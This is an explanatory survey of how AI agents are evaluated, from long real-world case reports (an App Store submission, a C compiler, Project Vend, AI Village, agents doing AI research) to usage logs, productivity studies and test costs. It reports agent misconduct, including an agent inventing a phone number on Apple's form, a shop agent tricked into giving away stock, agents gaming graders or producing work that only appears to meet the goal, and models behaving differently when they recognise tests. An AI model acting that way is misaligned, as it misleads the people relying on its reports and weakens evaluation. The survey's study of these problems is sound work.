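The model judge put the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, so it could help track which models are ahead. But it made the two new models seem two to three times as successful as they were. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and supply realistic pictures of it. It made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open and inspect the 3D file to see this, and agents are still poor at using such software. A model judge with that weakness rewards work that looks finished, even if a client would find it unfinished when trying to build from it.

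## Case reports of agents on long tasks in the real world

To find out whether an agent can handle the forms, passwords and other people involved in a real job, an evaluator has to give it the whole job and follow what it does. Experts who judge only the finished work can't see this. Several groups have run such evaluations since 2025. Their reports usually cover one long task, so they are more like a doctor's account of a single patient than a clinical trial.

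### Five criteria and the best case

These reports describe open-world evaluations, which Kapoor and colleagues identify by five criteria. The table shows how the criteria apply to their own App Store test and to the C compiler that Anthropic's agents wrote.

| Criterion | Typical of an open-world evaluation | App Store test | C compiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | live users, services or platforms | Apple's live review process | sandbox |
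| Length and complexity | days or weeks of human work, in many connected steps | several days, mostly waiting for review | two weeks of agents' work |
| Number of tasks | one or a few | one | one |
| Human intervention | allowed for obstacles unrelated to the ability under test | five times | allowed |
| Method of judging | mainly close reading of what the agent did | transcripts, and whether the app reached the store | qualitative, plus standard test suites |

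Kapoor and colleagues want to know the most an agent can do. A single run may be enough to show that an agent can do a task at all, provided the evaluators give it enough money and remove incidental obstacles. Such a result can serve as an early warning, giving companies and governments some time to prepare before the ability becomes cheap and common.

### Publishing an app

Kapoor and colleagues run such evaluations through a project called CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations). In its first experiment, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in the App Store. The researchers were less interested in the code than in the publishing process, which requires a developer to sign the app with certificates, put a privacy policy on a public web page, prepare screenshots, complete questionnaires and respond to Apple's reviewers. They counted the experiment as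 a success if the app reached the store, and they recorded every time a person had to step in.

The agent used Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. It had full control of a virtual Mac and its own accounts with GitHub, Gmail and Apple's developer programme. Setting this up took about eight hours of staff time and $50. The team then did two dry runs, which exposed faults in the scaffold. They stopped both before submission to avoid burdening Apple's reviewers.

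In the main run, the agent took about 45 minutes to write an app for breathing exercises, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and submit everything. It then checked for an answer every five minutes until Apple approved the app ten days later. This waiting accounted for all but about $25 of the $1,000 cost. Partway through the wait, the agent began to delegate the checks to helper agents and keep shorter notes without being told to, and its running cost fell from $35 an hour to $3. At the higher rate, ten days of checking would have cost about $8,400.

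People intervened five times. Four interventions were due to Apple's rules or the test setup. For example, Apple blocks programs from approving two-factor logins, and the scaffold crashed once. The fifth was avoidable, because the agent couldn't find login details the team had already given it. After a team member suggested reusing them, the agent found a stored key that let it resume checking without logging in.

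The agent also invented a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking the team for one, and nobody noticed until later. Apple still approved the app, which had a sound switch that does nothing and a store screenshot with obvious formatting errors, so the approval is weak evidence of quality. Because the reviewers raised no objections, the experiment didn't test how the agent would handle a rejection.

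The researchers told the agent that this was a test because they reasoned that capable models increasingly recognise tests anyway, and that an agent that gets an app published has shown it can do so whether or not it knew. Telling it also let them explain that it could ask for help with obstacles such as CAPTCHAs, but that avoidable requests would count against it. However, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge, the agent may have invented the phone number because it knew it was being evaluated, and an agent that loses credit for asking for help has a reason to make something up.

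They warned Apple four weeks before publishing the result. A spammer would pay for the setup only once and could then submit each app for about $25 by checking on the reviews less often.

### A compiler whose meaning was disputed

In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic published the C compiler experiment. According to Kapoor and colleagues' survey of earlier cases, the agents' compiler could compile the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), the database PostgreSQL and the game Doom. It passed 99% of a demanding set of tests written for GCC, a widely used compiler. But it was less efficient than GCC with all optimisation switched off, and once its code reached about 100,000 lines, fixing one bug tended to break something else. Users also complained that it failed on "hello world", the simplest program a beginner writes.

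Enthusiasts saw the compiler as months of expert engineering done in days, while critics found it poor compared with what a competent engineer would have produced. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the two sides disagreed because the report didn't specify which ability the experiment was meant to measure. The experiment is strong evidence that agents can work productively for two weeks on a well-specified task, but much weaker evidence that they can produce software other people can rely on. Evaluators should therefore name the ability they want to measure before the run and explain what a success would imply.

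The compiler task was long but well defined, because a C compiler has a precise specification and ready-made tests, which also make a task easy to train for. So although the experiment wasn't bound by a benchmark's usual limits on budget and length, it doesn't address the worry that agents do best on work that a program can check.

### A shop and a village

In Project Vend, which Anthropic and the company Andon Labs began in June 2025, agents have had to deal with customers. Kapoor and colleagues describe three phases of the project.

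| Phase | Agent and setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (from June 2025) | "Claudius", based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ran a small automated shop in Anthropic's office for several weeks | substantial losses from poor planning, invented facts and excessive discounts |
| 2 (2025) | newer models, several locations | a profit each week, but journalists tricked the agent into giving away stock |
| 3 (begun by 2026) | "Luna", based on Claude, manages a San Francisco shop with a three-year lease and can hire staff | the survey gives no results |

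The journalists worked for the *Wall Street Journal* and took part in a deliberate attempt to make the agent misbehave. Their success shows that an agent's behavior can depend on whom it deals with. The simulated customer in τ-bench follows a script and doesn't try to cheat the shop, while a real customer may try many ways to get free goods. A weekly profit earned mostly from honest customers doesn't show how the agent would cope with dishonest ones. The improvement between the phases also doesn't show how much better the newer models were, because the locations changed too.

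AI Village, run by the non-profit AI Digest since April 2025, gives several agents their own computers, a shared group chat and open-ended goals. *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, AI Village's own review, reports that while humans were active in the chat, the agents raised $2,000 for charity and brought 23 people together for an event in a park. After the chat was closed to humans, the agents earned $200 selling their own merchandise, recruited 39 participants for an experiment they had designed, and gained 98 newsletter subscribers.

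The review describes the later achievements as almost fully autonomous but adds that the customers and audience were often people who already followed the project. An agent without such a following would probably have sold less. The review also reports that agents improved greatly during the year. OpenAI's o3 regularly abandoned its goal to work on spreadsheets and hallucinated that it had a phone or a budget, while models from late 2025 were much more effective. This is useful evidence of progress on long, vague goals, although the goals and conditions changed along with the models.

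These observations can reveal problems that take weeks to develop, and both projects involve people acting for their own reasons. But the organisers wrote most of the accounts. Even the survey isn't fully independent, because one of its authors works at AI Digest.

### Research questions nobody had published

A later CRUX study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' authors then graded the results as they would a submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Kirgis and colleagues call this a "shadow evaluation". The agents couldn't find the answers online or remember them from training, and the graders had spent months on the same questions.

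For each of two research questions, an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and further credit for experiments. The first question was whether researchers can separate, measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The second was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables has become less accurate because the data have changed.

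The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. But the judges scored the two papers 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. In one paper, the agent tried a few ways of detecting the loss of accuracy and then concluded that no method of that kind could work. The judges found a few minor results interesting.

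The agents started well, with hypotheses much like the original authors' early ideas, but they tested these on small or artificial datasets and dropped them too quickly. In the study of personality traits, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. David Africa, one of the judges, observed that its hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

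A separate AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it pointed out many of the faults that the judges later criticised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed a new approach. The reviewer may still not be a good judge of research, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have reached the same verdicts.

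The team repeated one of the two experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent found a dataset with real changes to test its method on, which was better than the mostly artificial changes in the earlier run. Its experiments were still too small, and it made no new contribution. It used up its $3,000 model budget in just over two days, whereas the Claude agents had left more than half of theirs unspent.

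### How far to trust the rejections

The judges knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own solutions. Blind review would have removed these biases, but it is also unreliable. When two NeurIPS committees assessed the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Scores of 1 and 2 are so low that only a very large bias could have made the judges reject acceptable papers.

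The lack of a human comparison is a more serious limitation. The original authors had months and used far more computing power, and no other researcher attempted the same questions in six days. The study therefore shows that the agents' papers fell short of a good conference paper, but not how they compare with what a person could do in that time. Kirgis and colleagues argue that more time would have produced longer papers with the same faults. The unspent budgets support this claim for the Claude agents.

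The core team is known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves without human help, and it discloses this as a possible bias. Before seeing any results, twelve collaborators recorded their predictions. Their median estimate of the chance of a "weak accept" or better was 30%. Nine of the eleven who answered another question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, which was too pessimistic.

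What the result implies for the speed of AI research depends on how much of that research is engineering. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, appeal to Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster. If a share s of the work becomes k times as fast, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k).

If engineering is half of a project and agents do that half 100 times as fast, the whole project will be only about twice as fast, because people still have to do the other half. If engineering is 95% of the work, the project will be about 17 times as fast. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that nobody knows how much progress AI companies could make on measurable tasks alone.

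### What transcripts reveal

Most of these findings come from the transcripts. Knowing whether the app was published wouldn't reveal the invented phone number, and the judges' scores don't show that an agent stopped exploring after five hours. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues argued in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (May 2026) that benchmarks also require log analysis.

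An agent can pass a test by looking up the answer online, copying a fix from a later version of the project or changing the code that was supposed to grade it, and the grade alone won't show this. An agent can also fail because a tool is missing or the grader is too strict. A coding agent that makes a typo gets the same zero as one that deletes a whole branch of a project, so the grade doesn't distinguish harmless failures from disastrous ones.

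Kirgis and colleagues read transcripts from the airline tasks in τ-bench. They found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had caused pass^5, the chance of succeeding on all five tries, to understate the best agents' ability by nearly 50%. But the transcripts also showed failures that would probably be catastrophic at a real airline, so even a corrected score wouldn't have been enough to justify using the agents.

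Kirgis and colleagues reject the objection that only outcomes matter. They point out that an agent that considers deceiving its evaluators before it answers honestly produces the same outcome as one that never considers it. Someone deciding whether to trust the agent would want to know whether it had considered deception.

A harder objection to answer is that reading transcripts is unreliable. A long task can produce hundreds of millions of tokens (words or parts of words), far more than anyone can read, so evaluators search them with other models and may miss things. The team behind the research study spent over a hundred hours on its transcripts, and its members still disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, lacked judgement or had become fixed on their first ideas. Readers may also be more likely to notice the failures they expect.

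One confirmed case is enough to show that an agent can invent contact details. To estimate how often it does so, evaluators would have to define what counts, search every transcript in the same way and check a sample by hand. Publishing the transcripts lets others repeat the analysis. Kapoor and colleagues published the transcripts from the App Store test, but the detailed transcripts for one of the research study's two papers were withheld because that paper wasn't yet public.

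### What a single run can establish

A fair criticism of these reports is that each rests on very few runs. A single success shows that the agent can do the task under those conditions, but not that it usually will, because an agent with a 5% success rate will sometimes succeed on its first try. A single failure is little evidence about what is possible, since an agent with a 95% success rate will sometimes fail, and a better scaffold might have helped.

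Published successes can also be a biased sample. If ten groups try a task at which agents succeed 10% of the time, there is a 65% chance that at least one will succeed. If only successful groups publish, readers won't see the failures. Kapoor and colleagues recommend reporting, where possible, the success rate per dollar or the chance of at least one success in many tries.

Single runs are also a poor way to rank models. If one agent succeeds 80% of the time and another 50%, and each gets one try, they will get the same result half the time. In another 10% of cases, only the worse agent will succeed.

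Reading the transcripts of failed runs can be more informative than counting the failures. Two Claude runs and the repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol failed to produce good research, but three failures in a row are still compatible with a success rate of up to 63%. The Claude agents had money left in their budgets, so they probably didn't fail for lack of it, and similar mistakes in all three runs make bad luck a less likely explanation. This is a reason to expect the same agents to fail again on similar questions, but not to expect future agents to fail. The researchers plan to test newer models on more papers.

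### The agent's work and the help it got

People can help an agent before a run as well as during it. In February 2026, an engineer at Cloudflare used Claude to rebuild most of Next.js, a popular tool for making websites, for about $1,100. Critics pointed out that people had already done much of the work by writing the tests and software the project relied on. In another experiment from the survey by Kapoor and colleagues, agents had to train a model to work like a general-purpose computer. Working alone, Claude Code and Codex both produced solutions that only appeared to meet the goal. Claude Code succeeded when people guided it, so the result reflects their work as well as the agent's.

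| Experiment | Help from people | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| App Store test | setup, two dry runs, five interventions | an agent can publish a simple app with occasional help |
| Rebuilding Next.js | existing tests and software, an engineer's guidance | an agent can help rebuild a well-tested program |
| AI Village's charity drive | people active in the chat | agents and people together can raise money |
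| AI research | questions, a repaired scaffold, an extra day, a request for clearer writing | agents can do the engineering for a research project |

Counting interventions requires judgement. Kapoor and colleagues blamed the crash in the App Store test on the infrastructure, but a company that wanted to leave an agent unattended would count it as a failure because somebody had to restart the system. Evaluators should record when, why and how people stepped in, so that readers can do their own count.

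An agent's failure can be more convincing if it had help, even though the same help would make a success less impressive. After the agents in the AI research study submitted their papers, the team gave them an extra day and asked for clearer writing, but the judges still rejected the results. The faulty scaffold may partly excuse the agents, however. Even after the team repaired it, it had to restart one agent's session 14 times and the other's five times, and each time the agent lost track of part of its work. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that this changed the outcome, because the two papers had similar faults even though one agent was restarted almost three times as often.

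## Records of deployed systems and surveys of their users

A case report follows one agent through one long task. Agents in everyday use leave records of thousands or millions of real tasks, and researchers can also survey their users. The table shows how researchers turn four kinds of evidence from this use into measurements.

| Source | How it yields a measurement | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
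| Usage logs | a model sorts sessions or actions into categories, and researchers see the totals | whether the work was any good |
| Comparisons of versions on live users | the platform gives each new session a version at random and compares ratings | ratings from most users |
| Output records, such as merged code | researchers count finished work before and after people adopt AI | what the same people would have done without AI |
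| Surveys | users estimate how much AI helps them | a check on the estimates |

Companies and regulators keep most such records for purposes other than evaluation. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) warn against using them to rank systems. In their example of self-driving cars, a company whose cars drive more miles will report more crashes, even if its cars are as safe as a competitor's. Similarly, an airline agent that draws 50 complaints may be better than one that draws 10, if it serves ten times as many customers. The company that runs a system usually has the data to correct for differences in use, but it also has an interest in the result.

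### Logs of how people use agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on two sets of logs. One comes from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, whose sessions Anthropic can follow from beginning to end. The other is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a command) made by agents that customers built on Anthropic's models. Anthropic can see the context of each of these calls but can't reliably link them into sessions.

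To protect privacy, the researchers don't read users' conversations. Instead, Claude classifies each session or action, for instance by how complex the task is, and groups similar ones together. The researchers can therefore check the classifications only on internal data. The system also drops any group that comes from too few customers, so rare uses disappear from the results.

In Claude Code, Anthropic measures autonomy by the length of a turn, which is the time from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It rose smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, so Anthropic thinks users' growing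 trust and improvements to the product also contributed.

This measure also depends on who is using the product. Suppose one in 500 turns by experienced users lasts over 45 minutes, and new users never let the agent run that long. If each group accounts for half of all turns, the 99.9th percentile is 45 minutes. If the number of new users then triples, the percentile will fall, although nobody has changed how they work. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users doubled, and Anthropic suggests the growth in users as one possible reason.

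Anthropic concludes that people give agents less freedom than the agents can handle. It cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't directly comparable with the length of a turn, because an agent might do five hours of human work in 20 minutes. Records from its own staff are better evidence. Between August and December, Claude's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the number of times staff stepped in fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. However, Anthropic used Claude itself to judge which tasks had succeeded.

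New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had used it 750 times. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving every action to watching and stepping in when necessary. But people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start, and they may give the agent harder tasks.

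Among the customers' agents, 73% of actions seemed to involve a human in some way, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible. The first figure may be too high, because Claude sometimes labeled actions as involving a human when they didn't. It may also miss reviews that customers do later, where Anthropic can't see them. Anthropic also can't tell whether a financial trade was real or part of a test. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, but counting actions gives long jobs more weight. A coding session with 200 actions counts 100 times as much as a customer service reply with two.

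A later Anthropic study extends the Claude Code records to April 2026, with about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people. It examines whether people without formal coding experience can direct an agent through complex technical work.

### Benchmark scores and the ratings of live users

Logs from one company can't show whether its users would prefer another company's model. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, studied users' preferences on the web version of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. About 15,000 people used it for their own work in more than 36,000 sessions. The platform randomly assigned each new conversation to a version of the agent, and users could rate it from one to five stars after each stretch of work.

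Users rated only about 5% of interactions. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a program to predict ratings from 15 features of a session, such as the user's mood and the type of task. Their method, called PULSE, combines these predictions with the users' own ratings. The estimate for each version is

average rating + λ · (average prediction for unrated sessions − average prediction for rated sessions),

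where λ sets the weight of the predictions. If rated sessions average 4.2 stars, and the program predicts 4.1 for them and 3.9 for the unrated ones, the estimate with λ = 1 is 4.0. The correction works only if the program's errors are similar in both groups, which is uncertain because people who gave ratings also tended to send more messages.

Chen and colleagues report that the predictions narrowed their confidence intervals by about 40%. This is surprising because the correlation between predicted and actual ratings was only 0.29. By the usual formula for this method, this correlation would narrow the intervals by about 4%, and a 40% reduction would require a correlation of about 0.8. The program may have fitted the ratings in its training data better than it predicts new ones, in which case the published intervals are too narrow.

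Users rated Claude Sonnet 4 about 6% higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They rated GPT-5 about 8% lower than Claude Sonnet 4, even though GPT-5 had beaten Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven related benchmarks. In the table, positive numbers mean GPT-5 did better.

| Kind of work | Difference in user ratings | Difference in benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing failed automatic checks | +24.1% | +28.9% |
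| Fixing faults in a project | +7.5% | +1.8% |
| Testing code | +4.0% | +21.8% |
| Administrative tasks | −4.6% | −0.8% |
| Fixing vaguely described faults | −6.1% | +15.8% |
| Research | −7.8% | +14.6% |
| Writing code from scratch | −17.9% | +19.0% |

Chen and colleagues report a weak negative correlation between the two columns, −0.18 in their table and −0.11 in their text. But the seven pairs of figures they published have a correlation of about +0.30. With so few pairs, none of these values is clearly different from zero. Some kinds of work had as few as 35 ratings, so chance alone could shift a difference by more than 10 points.

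The overall result is better evidence, because users preferred the model that did worse on most of the benchmarks. The benchmarks may still have been right about which model solved more problems. Ratings also reflect how pleasant an agent is to work with, and in τ-bench, people often judged a conversation successful when the grader had failed it. Rated sessions with GPT-5 contained 32% fewer user messages and 16% fewer uploads of finished code, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that people gave up earlier. The study covers only three models, all of which now have successors. Researchers would have to repeat it with many more to find out how well benchmark scores predict users' preferences in general.

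Public voting sites such as LMArena cover many models. Visitors compare two answers without seeing which models wrote them, and the site turns their votes into ratings. But voters often don't check whether an answer is correct, so a long, confident or flattering answer can beat a better one. Many visitors probably want to try out models rather than get something done. A developer can also get too high a rating by testing several versions in private and publishing only the best result. If ten versions are equally good and each rating has a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 15 points too high on average.

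### Pull requests and releases

Unlike user ratings, records of finished code show what people produce with an agent. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code that colleagues can review before accepting, or merging, it. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set engineers the goal of doubling their merged pull requests within a year. The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

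Some of this increase might have happened without AI. He and colleagues therefore compare the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among colleagues whose use stayed the same. Their simplest model is

log(y) = a + b1 · Adopted + b2 · Post,

where y is a developer's number of pull requests in a month and a is that developer's usual level. Adopted is 1 in months when the developer used AI, and Post is 1 after the company announced the goal. A coefficient b multiplies output by e^b. Stricter versions allow for anything that affected all developers in a given month, and some also include how much code each developer has already written with AI. The estimate depends heavily on the version.

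| Calculation | Pull requests, as a multiple |
|---|---|
| Raw increase from early 2025 to April 2026 | 2.09 |
| Effect of AI at April 2026 levels of use | 1.72 |
| Same, allowing for changes in each month (main estimate) | 1.46 |
| Average effect since adoption, allowing for changes in each month | 1.22 |
| Average effect, compared only with developers not yet using AI | 1.14 to 1.18 |

The averages in the last two rows include the months just after adoption, so they will be lower than the effect in April 2026 if developers benefit more with practice. Chance could also explain the estimates in the last row. The 1.72 and 1.46 rely on the link between output and accumulated AI use, but productive developers accumulate more use simply because they write more code.

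Developers don't seem to have met the goal by splitting up their work, because the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. But the company's chosen measure didn't capture a decline in human review. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Developers didn't undo merged changes more often, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality but not against slower damage.

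Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, follow the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for sharing code, further towards the final product. They match each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week one year earlier, because many people who seem not to use AI now may be using it privately. The table shows the combined effect of tools that complete lines of code, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone.

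| Outcome | Multiple after adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured by commits, therefore rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain this by the human work between writing code and releasing it, such as review. If AI multiplies the output of one stage by A while human effort at the next stage stays the same, output at the next stage is multiplied by

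[θ · A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

θ is how strongly the next stage depends on the earlier one, and σ is how easily more code can replace human effort. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If θ is 0.5 (an invented value), doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and even unlimited code raises it by only 26%.

However, the figures for commits and releases describe different groups of people. Demirer and colleagues compare each developer with their own earlier average, so they must leave out anyone who had no releases before adopting AI when they measure releases. For OpenAI's Codex agent, this leaves 3,033 developers for releases, compared with 41,139 for commits. The least active developers had the largest percentage gains in commits, and people who publish releases are probably more active. Part of the drop from 180%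 to 30% may therefore come from this difference between the groups.

The figures are also averages of individual percentages. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2, and another from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, but their combined total rises by only 11%.

The two studies' results are closer than the figures of 2.09 times and 30% suggest. Both count pull requests, and Demirer and colleagues' multiple of 2.5 is higher than the company's 2.09. The study by He and colleagues didn't count releases, so the company may have doubled its pull requests while delivering new features only slightly faster. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, where the number of new apps generally rose, but total use of new apps in the apps' first three months did not.

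Neither study assigned AI at random, so neither fully isolates AI's effect. A developer may adopt a tool because a busy project is about to start, or may change how they work in the same month. In both studies, output before adoption followed the same trend as in the comparison group, and Demirer and colleagues found very small effects when people adopted two tools without AI. These results make other explanations less likely but don't rule them out. The company also had unlimited budgets for AI tools and was eager to use them, while the GitHub study covers only public projects.

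The unit of counting can also change a conclusion. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines 2,135 code projects from organisations that work on AI. Humans typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-written pull requests than of others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, so a few people who submit many pull requests may account for it.

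Epoch AI had three models estimate how long each change merged into OpenAI's public Codex project would have taken an engineer without AI. By these estimates, 8% of working days for 41 core contributors in the second quarter of 2026 produced at least 24 hours' worth of work, up from 2% a year earlier. The earlier figure is based on only two such days out of 101, and for the median change, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI treats the results as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something different.

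### What users say they gain

METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, with questions that distinguished the speed of their work from its value. Suppose a researcher spends four days on analysis that AI can't speed up, and one day having AI build a dashboard that would have taken her ten days. This work would have taken her 14 days without AI, so she seems 2.8 times as fast. But if the dashboard is worth only as much as a day and a half of analysis, her week is worth 10% more than five days of analysis.

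The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. Median answers to three differently worded questions about value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. For one of these questions, the median was 1.3 for March 2025, 2 for March 2026 and 2.5 as a forecast for March 2027. The answers were broadly consistent with one another, but consistent answers can still be wrong. In METR's first randomized trial, developers thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

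METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could examine public work by two of them, and judged that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial or because they do different work.

The sample may also overrepresent people who are enthusiastic about AI. METR recruited through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its own contacts, and only about 2% of those it emailed took part. The survey is still useful for tracking what workers believe, and repeating it with the same people would show whether their forecasts match what they later report. Checking whether AI doubled the value of their work requires evidence from outside the survey.

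### Evaluation awareness and tests built from past conversations

Records of use can also help with tests before a model's release. One problem with such tests is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that this awareness has already influenced the results of behavioural tests of alignment.

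An invented example shows how a model's ability to recognise tests can distort a comparison. Two models misbehave in 2% of ordinary conversations, but in only 0.5% of conversations they recognise as tests. If one recognises 20% of tests and the other 80%, their measured rates will be 1.7% and 0.8%. The model that recognises more tests will seem less than half as risky, although both behave the same in ordinary use.

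OpenAI tries to reduce this problem with a method it calls deployment simulation. It takes recent conversations between users and an existing model, removes that model's reply, and has the new model write one instead. The requests come from real users, so they contain fewer signs of a test than scenarios that researchers invent. They also cover ordinary use, whereas researchers usually design tests around the kinds of misbehaviour they already have in mind.

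*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compares such forecasts for GPT-5.4 with what happened after its release. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts got the direction right 92% of the time. Forecasts based on a set of deliberately challenging prompts were right 54% of the time, barely better than chance. However, predicting the direction of a large change is easier than predicting how often a problem will occur. On measures of evaluation awareness, the replayed conversations looked much more like real use than traditional tests did.

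Finding rare problems requires replaying many conversations. If a model misbehaves once in 100,000 conversations, a replay of 100,000 has a 63% chance of including a case, and raising the chance to 95% takes about 300,000. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* points out that evaluators also need a method sensitive enough to find the case. Past conversations can't include uses that people will think of only once they have the new model. A replay also can't show how the user would have responded to the new model's reply, because the user's next message was a response to the old model's reply.

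Another difficulty is that outside evaluators don't have access to a company's private conversations. OpenAI examined whether WildChat, a public collection of chats, could serve instead. It had five of its models write new final replies for about 100,000 of these conversations and graded the replies for 19 kinds of misbehaviour, using recent private data as the standard for comparison. OpenAI had reason to expect differences, since people who agree to share their chats may avoid sensitive subjects, and the way people use AI has changed since the WildChat conversations took place.

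## Money, sample size and risk to outsiders

Replaying past conversations with a new model requires no new users, and nobody has to act on the model's replies. Most other realistic tests take up people's time, and some let an agent affect people who never agreed to take part. The time required and the risk to outsiders both limit how many results a study can collect.

### The cost of one result

Automated benchmarks are the cheapest source of results. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) report 21,730 agent runs with nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or $1.84 a run. Costs vary widely. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) used later data from the same leaderboard and found a median fee of $0.44 per task for the airline part of τ-bench. For a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, the median was $3.26, and the fee ranged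 from $0.08 to $32 depending on the model and scaffold.

Published prices differ even for the same benchmark. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) puts all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified at about $225, or 45 cents each, a seventh of Ndzomga's median. The two figures come from different sets of agents, so evaluators should budget for the agents they plan to test rather than for an average one.

Recent models can be expensive to test. In *Video2World* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build interactive simulations from videos, a task cost about $14 with Claude Fable 5.1 or Claude Opus 5 and about $6 with GPT-6 Astra, which had the second-highest score. Running nine systems on all 222 tasks would cost about $9,700 and take 1,044 hours of agents' time. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that one pass through SWE-bench Multimodal costs over $2,200 with the most expensive of three models. That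 is more than twice the cost of the App Store test, although the pass produces many results instead of one.

When an evaluation involves people, their time is often the main expense. Workers in the ChatBench study earned about 50 cents an answer. Seshadri and colleagues expected participants to need 35 to 40 minutes for four conversations with the simulated shop's agent. Specialists cost far more. Becker and colleagues paid their developers about $300 a task, or about $74,000 in total, which doesn't include the researchers' work labelling 143 hours of screen recordings by hand.

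METR (2026) paid its maintainers by the hour for expert reviews, with a bonus if their peers rated the reviews as high quality. It doesn't state the rate. At the $150 an hour that METR first paid its developers, the 109 minutes an expert needed to judge one of GPT-5's results on GDPval would cost about $270, and an 11-minute judgement on the Remote Labor Index about $28.

The table separates three kinds of cost. "Unknown" means that the figures above don't settle it.

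| One result | Model or computing fees | People's time | Set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated benchmark run | $1.84 on average | little per run | up to a person-week per benchmark, or hours with shared software |
| Conversation or answer from a paid participant | unknown | about 10 minutes, or 50 cents for an online worker | unknown |
| Expert review | none, if the work already exists | 11 to 109 minutes | unknown |
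| Task in METR's first trial | unknown | about $300 in pay | unknown |
| App Store test | about $1,000 | unknown for monitoring and reading transcripts | eight hours and $50 |

Tabassi and colleagues warn that the expense of field testing limits the number of possible evaluators, and that grants alone probably won't sustain independent ones. The App Store test relied on grants. An airline could afford a trial of its own agent, but it might not publish a result that would help its competitors.

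### Telling 50% from 60%

Suppose an airline's present agent succeeds with 50% of customers and a new one would succeed with 60%. The airline wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference (the study's "power") with a test at the 5% significance level. If p1 and p2 are the two success rates, each agent needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

results. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Here n is about 385, so the study needs 770 results in all. The next table prices them, assuming that a session with a participant costs $100. That is what 40 minutes cost at METR's original rate, and much more than an online worker earns.

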